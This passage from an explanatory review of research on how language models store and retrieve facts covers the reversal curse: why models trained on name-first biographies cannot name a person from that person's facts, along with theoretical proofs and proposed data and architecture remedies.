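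In the strongest causal test, the researchers identified the parameters that both biographies and questions had influenced most, returned them to their values before fine-tuning, and searched for the best combination of the remaining changes. In the mixed Llama, these shared parameters were only 0.47 million of the 5.08 million needed for recall, but they accounted for 58.2 percentage points of accuracy. The two-stage Llama had 0.38 million shared parameters, which accounted for 27.6 points. Recall therefore depends on parameters that serve both formats. The mixed model had about 24% more of them, but their effect was about twice as large, so their number is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The test was small, since the researchers estimated each parameter's influence from 20 people and measured accuracy on 1,000.

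Finally, they tested which words of a biography the models rely on. They gave each model either the full text before a person's job or only the name and the phrase that introduces the job, such as "was involved in work as". With only the name and phrase, a classifier on the mixed Llama's activations kept 81.6% of its accuracy, compared with 47.8% for the two-stage Llama. A question also provides the name and the type of fact. The result agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's probes, in which models trained on a single fixed biography seemed to need the preceding facts. The test also showed that the phrase matters, because accuracy was much lower with the name alone.

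### Earlier questions in larger models

*Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared training orders on real text. It used Llama-2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters and the opening sections of Wikipedia articles about events and works from 2023, most of which Llama-2 had not learned about. Another language model wrote roughly five questions for each article. The test questions were about 256 film articles, and the models trained on these articles but not on the questions. Questions about another 1,720 film articles were used for training.

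| Training | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 17.2% |
| Test articles only | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| All articles, then training questions | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| All articles and training questions mixed | 39.4% | 57.1% |
| Training questions with their articles, then test articles | 45.4% | 62.7% |
| None, but with the article in the prompt | 72.2% | 78.2% |

Questions at the end helped only a little, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, but accuracy was well above 9.7%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 had already learned something about retrieving facts during its original pretraining, which mixed documents and questions.

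Training on the questions before the new articles worked better than mixing everything. The smaller model did best, at 48.1%, when it trained first on the questions alone, then on the questions with their articles, and then on the test articles. The researchers imposed this order, which is close to the one Allen-Zhu and Li's models followed on their own. But with one pass over the questions and their articles instead of three, accuracy was 33.3%, below the result for mixing everything.

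Order mattered even with the same data and the same number of passes. When the model was trained on each question three times and then on its article three times, it scored 38.2% on the test articles. With the article first, it scored 27.2%, no better than without any training questions. Alternating between question and article narrowed the gap, with scores of 45.9% when the question came first and 43.2% when the article did.

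Jiang and colleagues also tested whether training on questions after the articles fails because the model forgets the articles. They mixed the test articles back into the question stage, and accuracy was 30.2%, compared with 30.3% without them. So training on text and questions together is not enough if the model has already memorised the text. This fits the idea that the model has to see questions while it is still learning how to store the facts.

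Their other tests partly answer the exam objection. They trained the smaller model on questions and articles about subjects other than films, and then on the film articles. It answered 36.9% of the film questions correctly, compared with 23.6% when the questions came last. They also trained a model prepared in the same way on biographies from bioS, without any questions about the invented people. It answered 58.1% of the questions about them correctly, compared with 29.6% for Llama-2 without this preparation. Learning to retrieve facts therefore carries over to new subjects, at least in a model that has already been trained on a lot of ordinary text. Training on questions about other subjects works less well than training on questions about the same subject, and even the best results are far below those with the article in the prompt.

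Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, pretrained 1.8-billion-parameter models on nothing but instructions and answers. They fitted about 18 million templates, based on real users' queries, to web documents and took the answers mostly word for word from those documents. With the same number of training tokens, accuracy on MixEval, a selection of questions from existing benchmarks, rose from 17.8% to 31.7% on one collection of documents and from 24.0% to 33.0% on a larger one.

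Part of this gain may come from familiarity with the format, since the models trained on ordinary documents had no separate training in answering questions. Patel and colleagues note that other methods of turning documents into questions produced smaller gains, reaching 19.8% on the first collection and at most 27.1% on the second. They credit their larger gain to the variety and quality of their questions. Another possible reason is that the other methods usually put questions after the document, where a model can copy the answer from the text. Patel and colleagues' questions stand alone, like those in Allen-Zhu and Li's mixed training. But they drew questions from documents throughout the collection and held no documents back, so their results don't measure whether questions about some documents make facts in others extractable.

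Early question data can also improve skills. In *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025), Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues pretrained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens, 20% of them questions and answers that involve reasoning, mainly in mathematics, code and science. They report an average gain of 19%, which later fine-tuning could not fully reproduce even with more data. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), from the data company DatologyAI, found a similar advantage in pretraining on specialised text that developers normally save for fine-tuning.

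General question data does not always help. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) pretrained models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, added specialised data partway through, and then fine-tuned the models on various tasks. In the largest model, adding either general instructions or a mix of knowledge questions and dialogue lowered the final error on science questions only from 1.858 to 1.856. Adding code lowered the error on Python code from 2.174 to 1.888. The added data helped most when it was closer to the final task than web text was.

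These results limit the case for adding just any questions to pretraining, but they don't contradict the biography experiments, where the training and test questions had the same form. Liu and colleagues measured the models' performance on each task after fine-tuning, not whether they could extract facts from particular documents. They also found that the best share of code depended on when they added it. The models benefited from a large share early in training, but a smaller share worked better late, and adding more could not make up for the delay.

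## Asking for the person from the facts

Varied biographies and early questions both help a model answer questions that contain Anya Forger's name. Allen-Zhu and Li then reversed the questions, giving the facts and asking for the name. Accuracy on held-out people was close to zero for all sixteen versions of the biographies that begin with the name, including versions from which the same kind of model had learned to answer nearly every question that gave the name.

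### The ten questions

The questions use five selections of facts, each used once to ask for the person's first name and once to ask for the full name. The smallest selection is only a birth date, October 2, 1996. The largest includes all six of Anya's facts, starting with her major and university.

| Facts in the question | Possible combinations | Best expected accuracy for the full name |
|---|---|---|
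| Birth date | 67,200 | 52.0% |
| Birth date, birth city | 13.4 million | 99.6% |
| Major, university, employer | 7.9 million | 99.4% |
| Major, university, employer, birth city | 1.6 billion | above 99.9% |
| All six | about 10^14 | practically 100% |

The last column is what a model would score if it remembered every biography perfectly and could search its memory in either direction. Even this ideal model would sometimes be wrong, because several people may fit the question and it can name only one of them. Suppose $N$ people each have one of $D$ equally likely combinations of facts. For every combination that belongs to anybody, the ideal model gets one person right and misses any others. Its expected accuracy is therefore the expected number of combinations in use, divided by the number of people:

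$$\frac{D}{N}\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{D}\right)^{N}\right].$$

With 100,000 people and 67,200 possible dates, about 52,000 dates belong to somebody, so the ideal model would be right for 52% of people. About 23% of people share their date with nobody, and the rest of the 52% comes from correct guesses among people who share a date. These ceilings are calculated from the list sizes in the paper. Allen-Zhu and Li say only that a successful search should score significantly above zero on the ambiguous questions.

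Ambiguity could therefore lower a model's score by about half on the birth-date question, but by less than one percentage point on any of the others.

Random guessing gives the lower limit on accuracy. A random first name is right 0.25% of the time (1 in 400), and a full name picked at random from the population is right 0.001% of the time (1 in 100,000).

The easiest of the ten questions gives all six facts and asks for the first name. A first name is a better test than a last name. In a forward test, Allen-Zhu and Li found that models could state held-out people's complete birth dates with 100% accuracy, but the birth year alone with only about 20%. The biographies always gave the month and day before the year, and the models apparently had to produce those first. A model asked for only a last name, such as "Forger", could fail for the same reason in either direction.

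### Near zero by both training routes

For the first route, Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained models on biographies alone, then fine-tuned them with LoRA on the ten questions about half of the people. They tried two sizes of LoRA update to the attention layers and kept the better result.

The second route was mixed training. The researchers added it because they were reporting a negative result and wanted to give the models every chance to succeed. Starting from random parameters, these models trained on everyone's biographies together with the ten questions about half of the people. In the forward experiments, 80% of the training tokens came from questions. Inverse questions are longer, so the researchers also tried 50%, and again kept the better result.

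Accuracy was near zero in all 320 combinations of sixteen datasets, ten questions and two routes. The most heavily varied dataset has five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, with the full name in every sentence. Even with this dataset, the models could not give a person's first name from all six facts. Llama-style networks of the same size failed in the same way.

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) reran part of the experiment as a baseline for a new training method and reported more precise figures than "near zero". They used five reworded and shuffled biographies per person from bioS, and five written by Llama from bioR. They asked for the full name given all six facts, four facts, three facts or the birth date. With ordinary training, accuracy rounded to 0.0%, or fewer than one right answer in 2,000, on all four questions,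 in both datasets and by both routes.

Even when they asked for the last name alone, accuracy was 0.1% to 0.2%, no better than the 0.2% baseline for guessing.

Models trained on the same bioS biographies answered the six forward questions with 99.6% to 100% accuracy. On bioR, accuracy was 92.1% to 99.9%. Weak training is therefore unlikely to explain the zeros. The researchers used twice the original batch size and chose the best of three learning rates, and their forward scores were slightly higher than in the original experiment.

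Allen-Zhu worked on both papers, so the rerun is not an independent replication. But it adds a test on the more natural prose of bioR, which the original paper left out of its inverse tests. The failure also appears there, so it is evidently not specific to the templates.

### Fifty thousand examples in the right direction

For each of 50,000 people, the training text in the mixed runs contained a biography with the name first and ten questions whose answers put the name last. A model could in principle have learned from these people that the two directions always agree and then applied that rule to Anya, but none did. In their slides, Allen-Zhu and Li call the reversed fine-tuning data "useless".

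Berglund and colleagues had similarly given models thirty facts in both orders, but thirty examples may be too few to teach a general rule. That explanation is much less likely with fifty thousand people and ten questions each.

Mixed training worked well for forward questions, but in that case Anya's biography already gives her facts after her name. The model only has to learn from the questions about other people how the question format relates to what it has stored.

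To answer an inverse question about Anya, the model needs $p(n \mid a)$, where $n$ is her name and $a$ is her facts, but no training text about her raises this probability. Her biography begins with her name, right after a separator that gives no clue about who comes next, so the best possible prediction there gives each of the 100,000 people an equal chance.

If a person appears in the training questions, the model can reduce its error by memorising links from that person's facts to their name, in addition to the links it already has from the name to the facts. Next-token prediction doesn't require it to derive one set of links from the other. This would explain why 50,000 examples don't help with people who aren't in the training questions, although accuracy scores alone can't confirm that the network stores the two sets separately.

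Golovneva and colleagues found the same thing in a test without biographies. They paired 10,000 invented entities with 10,000 others, such as "a12 a64" with "b54 b42", and wrote each pair as a statement that one has the other as a feature. They trained an eight-layer network on all the forward statements and half of the reversed ones. After 500 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the reversals left out of training was 0.0%, whether the names had two, three or five words.

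Each entity there has exactly one partner, so the answer is never ambiguous, and the model doesn't have to combine several facts. The rule is also as simple as possible, and the training data contains thousands of examples of it.

### Why repeating the name does not help

Accuracy on inverse search remained near zero even when the biographies repeated the full name in every sentence. This repetition seems to provide what inverse search needs, because facts come before every mention of the name after the first. For example, the second sentence of a biography might read "Anya Briar Forger spent her early years in Princeton, NJ", after the first sentence has given her birth date.

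The likely reason is that the model can copy the name. When it predicts the second "Anya Briar Forger", the same three words are a few tokens back, at the start of the biography. What training raises at that position is

$$p(n \mid n, a_1),$$

where $a_1$ is the birth date, and copying makes this probability almost 1 whether or not the model has ever linked the date to Anya. With hardly any error left, training has almost nothing to push the model towards learning the link. In an inverse question there is no earlier mention to copy.

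This explanation is an inference, but it agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's condition for success, that some facts must come before the *first* appearance of the name. It also closely resembles what happens in forward extraction, where models trained on one fixed biography per person could predict later facts from earlier ones and so never had to use the name.

Two of the datasets come close to testing it directly. Both give each person five reworded biographies in a fixed order, and in both, the second sentence starts with Anya's full name, right after her birth date. Inverse search fails when the first sentence also starts with her name, and improves when it starts with "The person" instead. Only the dataset that starts with her name keeps repeating it in later sentences, but the extra repetitions are unlikely to cause the failure.

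### Moving the name

The dataset whose biographies start with "The person" is one of four that Allen-Zhu and Li built to compare. All four use the same people, facts and inverse questions, and have five reworded biographies per person.

| Position of the name | Facts before it | Inverse questions that use only those facts |
|---|---|---|
| Second sentence | Birth date | Birth date |
| Third sentence | Birth date, birth city | Birth date; birth date and city |
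| End, fixed order | All six | All of them |
| End, shuffled order | All six | All of them |

In the name-last versions, the final sentence reads "The person's name is Anya Briar Forger."

Accuracy on held-out people improved when the biographies put facts before the name. This is the most informative comparison in the experiment because only the order of the text changed, which rules out several other explanations for the zeros. The networks were the same size and had the same practice with questions, and a held-out person's full name was never the answer to a training question with either kind of biography.

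Each version should help with questions that supply the facts placed before the name, because pretraining teaches the model to predict each word from the text before it. With the name in the second sentence, the model learns to predict the name from the birth date, as the shortest question requires, though the ceiling is still 52%. A question that gives Anya's major, university and employer should gain nothing from this version, because those facts still come after her name. With the name in the third sentence, the model learns to predict it from the date and city together, so this version best fits the two-fact question.

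Name-last biographies cover the facts in every question, but they match the six-fact question most closely. Even that question orders the facts differently from the fixed-order biography, which starts with the birth date. The question starts with the major and university and gives the birth date and city afterwards. Shuffling the facts prepares a model better for this difference, because the model has to produce the name after seeing them in many different orders.

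Putting Anya's name after all her facts would probably make forward questions harder, because no text would then train the model to produce a fact from her name. The effect could be large, since Berglund and colleagues' largest model almost never gave the description from the name when it had learned the description first. To answer both kinds of question, a model therefore needs training text in both orders. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend having a language model rewrite documents before pretraining so that some versions state the facts in reverse.

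### When the question gives only a birth date

Putting the name last does not help models find a person from a birth date alone. Golovneva and colleagues report near-zero accuracy on this task, both for models trained on the name-last biographies in the original experiment and for their own models. They trained their models on each bioS biography twice, once as written and once in reverse order with names and places kept intact. The reversed copy puts the facts before the name.

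| Facts in the question | Ceiling | Fine-tuned | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | practically 100% | 83.9% | 99.0% |
| Major, university, employer, birth city | above 99.9% | 74.9% | 98.8% |
| Major, university, employer | 99.4% | 23.9% | 87.8% |
| Birth date | 52.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Golovneva and colleagues explain that when the name comes near the end, the model stores it jointly in all the facts. In terms of the objective, name-last text raises

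$$p(n \mid a_1, a_2, a_3, a_4, a_5, a_6),$$

while the shortest question needs $p(n \mid a_1)$. A model can become very good at the first without learning anything about the second. They point to the probes that Allen-Zhu and Li used on forward facts, which found a similar dependence on everything that came earlier in the text.

The fine-tuned model's results on three and four facts support this. Anya's major, university and employer are enough to identify her, since fewer than 2% of people share that combination with anyone else. Yet accuracy falls from 74.9% to 23.9% when the question leaves out the birth city. The model seems to need nearly all the clues it had in pretraining, even when fewer would identify the person.

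If the network stored a separate link to Anya under each of her facts and added up the evidence, her birth date alone would put her among the one or two best candidates, and accuracy from birth dates should approach the 52% ceiling. The actual accuracy was 0.0%, which suggests that the network stores no usable link of that kind.

"Jointly in all the facts" may overstate the role of the birth date, though. The four-fact question leaves out the birth date and the company city, and the employer determines the city. With mixed training, omitting both lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points. The model can evidently find people almost perfectly without their birth dates, so perhaps it never learned to make much use of them.

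A date is also hard to use as a clue. About 8,300 people were born in October and about 500 in 1996, so neither the month nor the year narrows the search much on its own. The network would have to combine them with the day, and the other facts make that unnecessary. If this explanation is right, the date fails because better clues were always available, and a different single fact would fail because it fits hundreds of people. The data can't distinguish this explanation from fully joint storage, and both may be partly true.

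Even after training on birth-date questions about half of the people, with the correct names as answers, the models had 0.0% accuracy on the other half. The same kind of practice helped a great deal with the three-fact question when it was part of mixed training. A model can learn to identify a person from fewer facts than the text gave it, but apparently not from a birth date alone.

This matters for the advice to rewrite documents. If every rewritten biography lists everything about Anya and then names her, it will help someone who knows nearly all of those facts find her name, but it will do little for someone who knows only her birthday. There are 31 ways to select one or more of the five independent facts, and to help people who know only a few, a rewriter would have to put at least some of the smaller selections directly before the name.

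### "Impossible, period"

Allen-Zhu and Li wrote in a slide heading that inverse search is "impossible, period", and added that this holds regardless of model size, data size, training method or any other parameter. They made an exception on the slide for knowledge that already appears in reverse in the pretraining data. They were more cautious in the first version of the paper, where they wrote that a generative model "cannot typically" perform the search without such data.

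The evidence is strong for the models the researchers trained, whose accuracy at naming the person was near zero in every test. The researchers varied the wording, the order of the facts, the number of biographies, the use of the full name, the training stage at which questions appeared and the share of text that was questions. They tried two kinds of network and later repeated the test with larger models and populations. They let the models consider four candidate answers while writing, and found similar results without this.

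The phrase "training method" is too broad, because fine-tuning and mixed training are two schedules for the same objective, left-to-right next-token prediction. According to the first version of the paper, that objective is the reason for the failure, and a model such as BERT, which reads in both directions, can "somewhat mitigate" the problem. According to the slides, switching to such a model cannot help. Ma and colleagues' data recipe partly overcame the failure while keeping next-token prediction. The results support only the narrower claim that ordinary left-to-right training on name-first text does not produce inverse search, even with many reversed examples about other people.

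The experiment also requires the model to answer straight away. This matters because a model with good forward extraction already holds the information that the inverse question needs. If every person is equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(n \mid a) = \frac{p(a \mid n)}{\sum_{n'} p(a \mid n')},$$

where the sum runs over all 100,000 names. An outside program could put each name into the model, calculate how probable Anya's birth date and city are for that person, and choose the name with the highest result. With accurate forward probabilities, this would nearly always find her. It would also take 100,000 calculations to answer one question.

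Allen-Zhu and Li conclude from this failure that language models cannot be used as databases. That is fair for a model that has to answer directly, but a database with no index on birth dates would also have to search its entries one by one. The trained models similarly lack a quick way to get from the facts to the name.

The claim is harder to apply to commercial models because of its exception. Allen-Zhu and Li say that the task no longer counts as inverse search if the training text puts the facts before the name. This causes no problem in their controlled experiment, since they wrote the text and know its order. With GPT-4, a failure can count as evidence for the claim, but a success may only mean that the training data put the facts first.

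Their own test on real people shows the difficulty. They started with 33,617 people from Wikipedia whose birth dates, birthplaces, occupations and death dates were on record, and kept the 4,779 whose birth dates GPT-3.5 could state. Then they gave the models each person's birth date, birth city and occupation and asked for the full name. GPT-4 scored 42% and GPT-3.5 scored 23.9%, with half a mark for getting only the first or last name right. When going from the name to the facts, the models scored 99% and 89.5%.

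The selection favours the forward direction, because it kept only people whose dates GPT-3.5 had already produced from their names. The gap is probably still real, but at 42%, finding the name from the date is far from impossible. Lists of famous birthdays put the date before the name, and GPT-4 may have learned many of these people from such text. On *Pride and Prejudice*, whose sentences nearly always appear in the same order, GPT-4 gave the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. The contrast with birthdays fits the idea that the order of the training text decides what a model can retrieve.

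## Small models in which the failure can be proved

### The loss for one biography

The formula for the training loss gives a reason why the order of the text should matter. With $n$ for Anya Forger's name and $a_1, \dots, a_6$ for her facts, next-token prediction on one name-first biography minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(n) \;-\; \sum_{k=1}^{6} \log p(a_k \mid n, a_1, \dots, a_{k-1}).$$

The first term is the loss for predicting the name without any facts, so on average it can't fall below $\ln 100{,}000$, about 11.5. The other six terms are losses for predicting facts from inputs that always include the name. To answer an inverse question, the model needs a low value of $-\log p(n \mid a_1, \dots, a_6)$, but the sum contains no such term.

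Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, treat this as one case of a wider problem. Probability theory allows any order of prediction, because

$$p(n)\,p(a \mid n) = p(a)\,p(n \mid a).$$

A network doesn't have to satisfy this identity. It computes $p(a \mid n)$ and $p(n \mid a)$ from different inputs, and training on name-first text improves only the left-hand side. The name and the six facts, treated as seven units, can be arranged in 5,040 orders. Shuffling the facts after the name produces only the 720 orders that start with the name.

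The missing term does not fully explain the failure, because all of a model's predictions share the same parameters, and learning $p(a \mid n)$ could also change $p(n \mid a)$. For example, mixed training worked for forward questions about held-out people, although the loss had no term for those questions. A full explanation has to show that gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that lowers the loss, does not learn a general rule from reversed examples about other people. So far, researchers have proved this only for very simple networks.

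### A one-layer model and three people

Ma and colleagues analysed a one-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2 and Llama. It takes an entity and a relation, such as "Anya" and "born in", and outputs another entity, such as "Princeton".

They simplified the network in several ways. Every entity is one token, and its vector has a single non-zero coordinate that no other entity uses. Attention gives the two input tokens equal weight and does not change during training. Training adjusts only a matrix $W$, which the network stores as a product of two other matrices. Finally, the vector for the reverse relation is exactly the negative of the vector for the forward one. Apart from a constant factor, the score of a possible answer $y$ for an entity $s$ is then

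$$W_{y,s} + W_{y,r} \quad \text{(forward)}, \qquad W_{y,s} - W_{y,r} \quad \text{(reverse)},$$

where $r$ is the forward relation. The answer with the highest score is the most probable.

The weights keep growing during training, so only their proportions matter. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent tends towards the proportions of one particular kind of matrix. Among the matrices that score each correct training answer at least 1 above every wrong one, it is one with the smallest nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it is small when a few simple patterns are enough to describe the matrix.

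Suppose the training data contains only three forward facts: Anya was born in Princeton, Boris in Chicago and Clara in Denver. For three pairs, the solution in Ma and colleagues' proof gives the following matrix, with every entry multiplied by 24.

| Score for | Anya | Boris | Clara | Princeton | Chicago | Denver | "born in" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anya | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
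| Boris | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Clara | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Princeton | 17 | −7 | −7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Chicago | −7 | 17 | −7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Denver | −7 | −7 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Adding the "Anya" and "born in" columns gives the score of each possible answer to where Anya was born. Princeton scores 17 + 3 = 20 and every other answer scores −4, so Princeton leads by 24, or by 1 before the multiplication.

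To find who was born in Princeton, we subtract the "born in" column from the "Princeton" column. Every name scores 3 and every city scores −3. The model would therefore answer with a name, but Anya, Boris and Clara are tied.

The tie comes from the block of zeros where the city columns meet the name rows, which is where a link from Princeton to Anya would have to be stored. Ma and colleagues proved that the correct name ties with all the others whenever there are two or more pairs and the minimisation has a single solution.

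A smaller matrix shows why these weights stay at zero. For each person, four numbers measure how much more strongly the network links that person's own name and city than it links them to other people's:

$$\begin{pmatrix} f & g \\ l & m \end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $l$ is the link from the name to the city, and $g$ is the link from the city back to the name. The numbers $f$ and $m$ link the name and the city to themselves. The forward facts require $l$ to be at least 1 but do not constrain the other three numbers. With $l = 1$ and $f = m = 0$, the nuclear norm of the matrix is $1 + |g|$, which is smallest when $g = 0$. A reverse link would make the weights more complicated without improving any training answer.

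### Adding sentences with no new information

Ma and colleagues' remedy is to add training examples that map each entity to itself, such as "The name of Anya is Anya" and "The name of Princeton is Princeton". They call these examples the identity bridge. The idea comes from *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025), which studies questions that require two steps.

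The added examples say nothing about who was born where, but they require $f$ and $m$ to be at least 1. If $f$, $l$ and $m$ all equal 1, the nuclear norm of the small matrix for $g$ between 0 and 1 is

$$\sqrt{4 + (1-g)^2}.$$

The nuclear norm of the two-by-two matrix with $g$ in one corner and ones elsewhere falls from 2.24 at $g = 0$ to 2 at $g = 1$, because the matrix has rank two at $g = 0$ but rank one at $g = 1$. The same bias toward simple weights that kept the reverse link at zero now makes $g$ positive. The part of the norm that all the people share favors a smaller $g$, so $g$ may stay below 1. Ma and colleagues proved that $g$ is greater than zero and that the correct name gets the highest score of all possible answers. When they trained the one-layer model on ten pairs, the weights matched both theorems.

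The proof relies heavily on the assumption that the two relations have opposite vectors, because this builds the relationship between them into the network before training. Ma and colleagues justify the assumption by pointing to regularities in the word vectors of trained models, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes close to "queen". The assumption is a reasonable idealisation of a model already trained on a lot of text, but a network that starts from random parameters would have to learn the relationship from its training data.

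The 50% accuracy on reversed questions came from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a pretrained model fine-tuned on 100 invented couples with real first names, such as Alice and her husband Bob. The result was similar for parents and children.

The wording turned out to be crucial. Sentences of the form "The name of Alice is Alice" did not help at all, and the model learned to say that the wife of Bob is Bob. The successful version used three kinds of question and answer:

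- The name of Alice's husband is Bob (repeated six times).
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

"Alice's husband" and "Bob" now have the same name, and the model has to infer that they also have the same wife. Ma and colleagues proved that in the one-layer model this inference is equivalent to the original task.

The second sentence is true by definition, but it also trains the model to answer "Alice" to a question about a wife. This makes the remedy less neutral than it appears in the theorem, although the training data still contains no question about Bob's wife that uses his name. The remedy would also be hard to apply to the biographies. About 500 people were born in Anya's birth city, so "The person born in Anya's birth city is Anya" is misleading, and the sentence would have to combine several facts to identify her.

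The length of the names mattered even more. When the names were one-token numbers, accuracy was close to 100%, but with three-token names it was 10%. Accuracy also depended on weight decay, and was 12% at 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45. A full name such as "Anya Briar Forger" is at least three tokens long, so even with suitable sentences I would not expect the remedy to work nearly as well on the biographies.

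### A proof that includes reversed examples

Ma and colleagues' negative theorem covers only training on forward facts, so it doesn't explain why 50,000 reversed examples about other people failed to help. Zhu, Huang and colleagues addressed this question earlier, in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024). They trained a model on every pair but one in both directions and asked whether it would infer the missing direction of the remaining pair.

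Their simplest model gives each token a fixed random vector and scores $y$ as the continuation of $x$ by $x^\top \Theta y$, where $\Theta$ is the matrix that training adjusts. Let $\mathcal{L}(t)$ be the training loss at time $t$ and $\mathcal{L}^{\text{rev}}(t)$ the loss on the missing direction. If the vectors are long enough, then with high probability

$$\frac{\mathcal{L}^{\text{rev}}(t)}{\mathcal{L}^{\text{rev}}(0)} \;\geq\; \left(\frac{\mathcal{L}(t)}{\mathcal{L}(0)}\right)^{\epsilon}$$

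for any chosen $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, for example, the training loss could fall to a millionth of its starting value while the loss on the missing direction stayed above 87% of its own.

The reason is easiest to see if every token has its own coordinate. Training on "Anya, Princeton" raises the entry of $\Theta$ in Anya's row and Princeton's column. The reversed question uses the entry in Princeton's row and Anya's column, which need not equal the first. Reversed examples about Boris and Clara change entries in other rows. Hanlin Zhu and colleagues proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer, in which the probability of the missing answer never rises above that of a random token.

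The failure also appeared in a 24-layer network, which the proofs don't cover. The network learned 140 pairs in both directions and 60 in only one, with a single token for each entity. Even after 3,000 passes through the data, it did no better than random guessing on the 60 missing reversals.

The three theoretical accounts agree that training in one direction doesn't automatically teach the other, but they disagree about what would have to change. Kitouni and colleagues call the failure inherent in next-token prediction and recommend a different objective. Hanlin Zhu and colleagues attribute it to how unconstrained training with this objective changes the weights. Ma and colleagues keep the objective and change the data. Their positive result rules out the strongest form of Kitouni and colleagues' claim, that next-token prediction fails whatever the data, at least for their simplified network.

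A loss that always treated both directions alike would not be a good solution either. Hanlin Zhu and colleagues point out that a model trained this way on "John is tall" might learn to write "tall is John". Kitouni and colleagues note that "Alice likes Bob" does not imply "Bob likes Alice". A useful model has to learn which statements can be reversed and how the wording changes when they are.

### Networks that learn to reverse single-unit names

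Some networks do learn this rule. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trained GPT-2-style networks from scratch on facts that used a separate trainable vector for each entity and relation instead of written names. The training data contained six pairs of inverse relations, such as "wife" and "husband". It gave every fact in both directions for one group of entities but in only one direction for a second group, and the researchers tested the networks on the other direction.

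Wang and Sun measured mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's position in the model's ranking. A model would score 1 if it always ranked the correct answer first, and 0.5 if it always ranked it second. The networks scored between 0.81 and 0.975, with between 2,500 and 100,000 entities in the first group. Wang and Sun reported the checkpoint that did best on the test questions, which raises the scores a little but can't explain scores this high. The training used ordinary left-to-right prediction and no special data about the second group.

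Even Wang and Sun's one-layer networks succeeded, reaching 0.964 with 100,000 entities. This result shows how much Hanlin Zhu and colleagues' theorem depends on its assumptions, though it doesn't contradict the theorem. Their simplest model keeps the token vectors fixed, and their one-layer proof treats each entry of the combined weight matrix as if training could adjust it separately. In Wang and Sun's networks, training can change the token vectors, so training on one fact can affect how the network handles others.

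The 24-layer experiment might have failed because of too little training. It had only 140 two-way pairs, while Wang and Sun had thousands of entities and trained for three million steps. But many examples are not always enough. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test with 1,000 entities and 20 relations, such as "fiercer than" and its inverse "meeker than". The training data contains 19,800 facts in both directions and 200 in only one. When Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a next-token model from scratch on this data, its accuracy on the 200 missing reversals was near zero. Their experiment differs from Wang and Sun's in several ways, including the random tokens added around each fact, and neither experiment shows which difference matters.

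Wang and Sun's next experiment isolates one cause more clearly. They kept the 50,000-entity version of the task but gave each entity a two-token name, like a first and last name. Ten entities shared each token. Ordinary next-token models scored 0.0% on the missing reversals, whatever their depth.

They suggest two reasons. A network builds one internal representation of a name when it reads it and another when it is about to write it, and it may fail to connect the two. With a single vector for each entity, this connection is easier to learn. They call the other problem entanglement, meaning that training on one name also changes the representation of similar names. Suppose two names have representations $a$ and $b$, which the network computes from activations $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the layer below. A training step of size $\eta$ then changes the first by

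$$\Delta a = -\eta\,\lVert\alpha\rVert^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \;-\; \eta\,(\alpha^\top\beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}.$$

The first term corrects the error for $a$. The second adds a correction meant for $b$, and it grows with the overlap between the two sets of activations.

To test the first idea, Wang and Sun trained joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) to predict the internal representation of the next entity instead of the tokens of its name. The smallest network reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.864, but the deepest reached 0.230, a drop they expected if entanglement builds up from layer to layer. When 20 entities instead of ten shared each token, some of the deeper networks scored close to zero.

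Replacing part of the network with a memory layer, which gives each name almost separate storage, improved the results considerably. The memory layer did not help an ordinary next-token model, so both changes were necessary. Both also depend on information that the researchers supplied, such as where each name ends and that different names always refer to different entities.

These results fit Ma and colleagues' finding that their remedy worked best on one-token names. They also suggest that the biographies are a hard case, because each first name in them belongs to about 250 people, far more than in Wang and Sun's tests. But name length can't be the only obstacle, because Hanlin Zhu and colleagues' network failed with one-token names.

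### Family facts and the order of names

Changing the data and training settings can also make a difference, even with longer names. In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained 206-million-parameter models from scratch on 1,000 invented families of ten people. For half of the families, the text stated all eight relations: husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother and sister. For the other half, it omitted the father and mother relations, and the models were tested on supplying them. For example, if the training text said that Jamie's son was Dalton, the model had to name Dalton's mother.

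All 27 models learned the training text perfectly, but every model trained with a weight decay below 1 did badly on the test. At higher values, some models reached almost perfect accuracy while others still failed, depending on the random starting point. The researchers compared models above 98% accuracy with models below 40%, which is not much better than guessing among the three fathers or three mothers in each family.

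They then looked for a structure in the activations that would explain the difference. In a bilinear structure, each relation $r$ has a matrix $M_r$, and the score

$$s^\top M_r\, o$$

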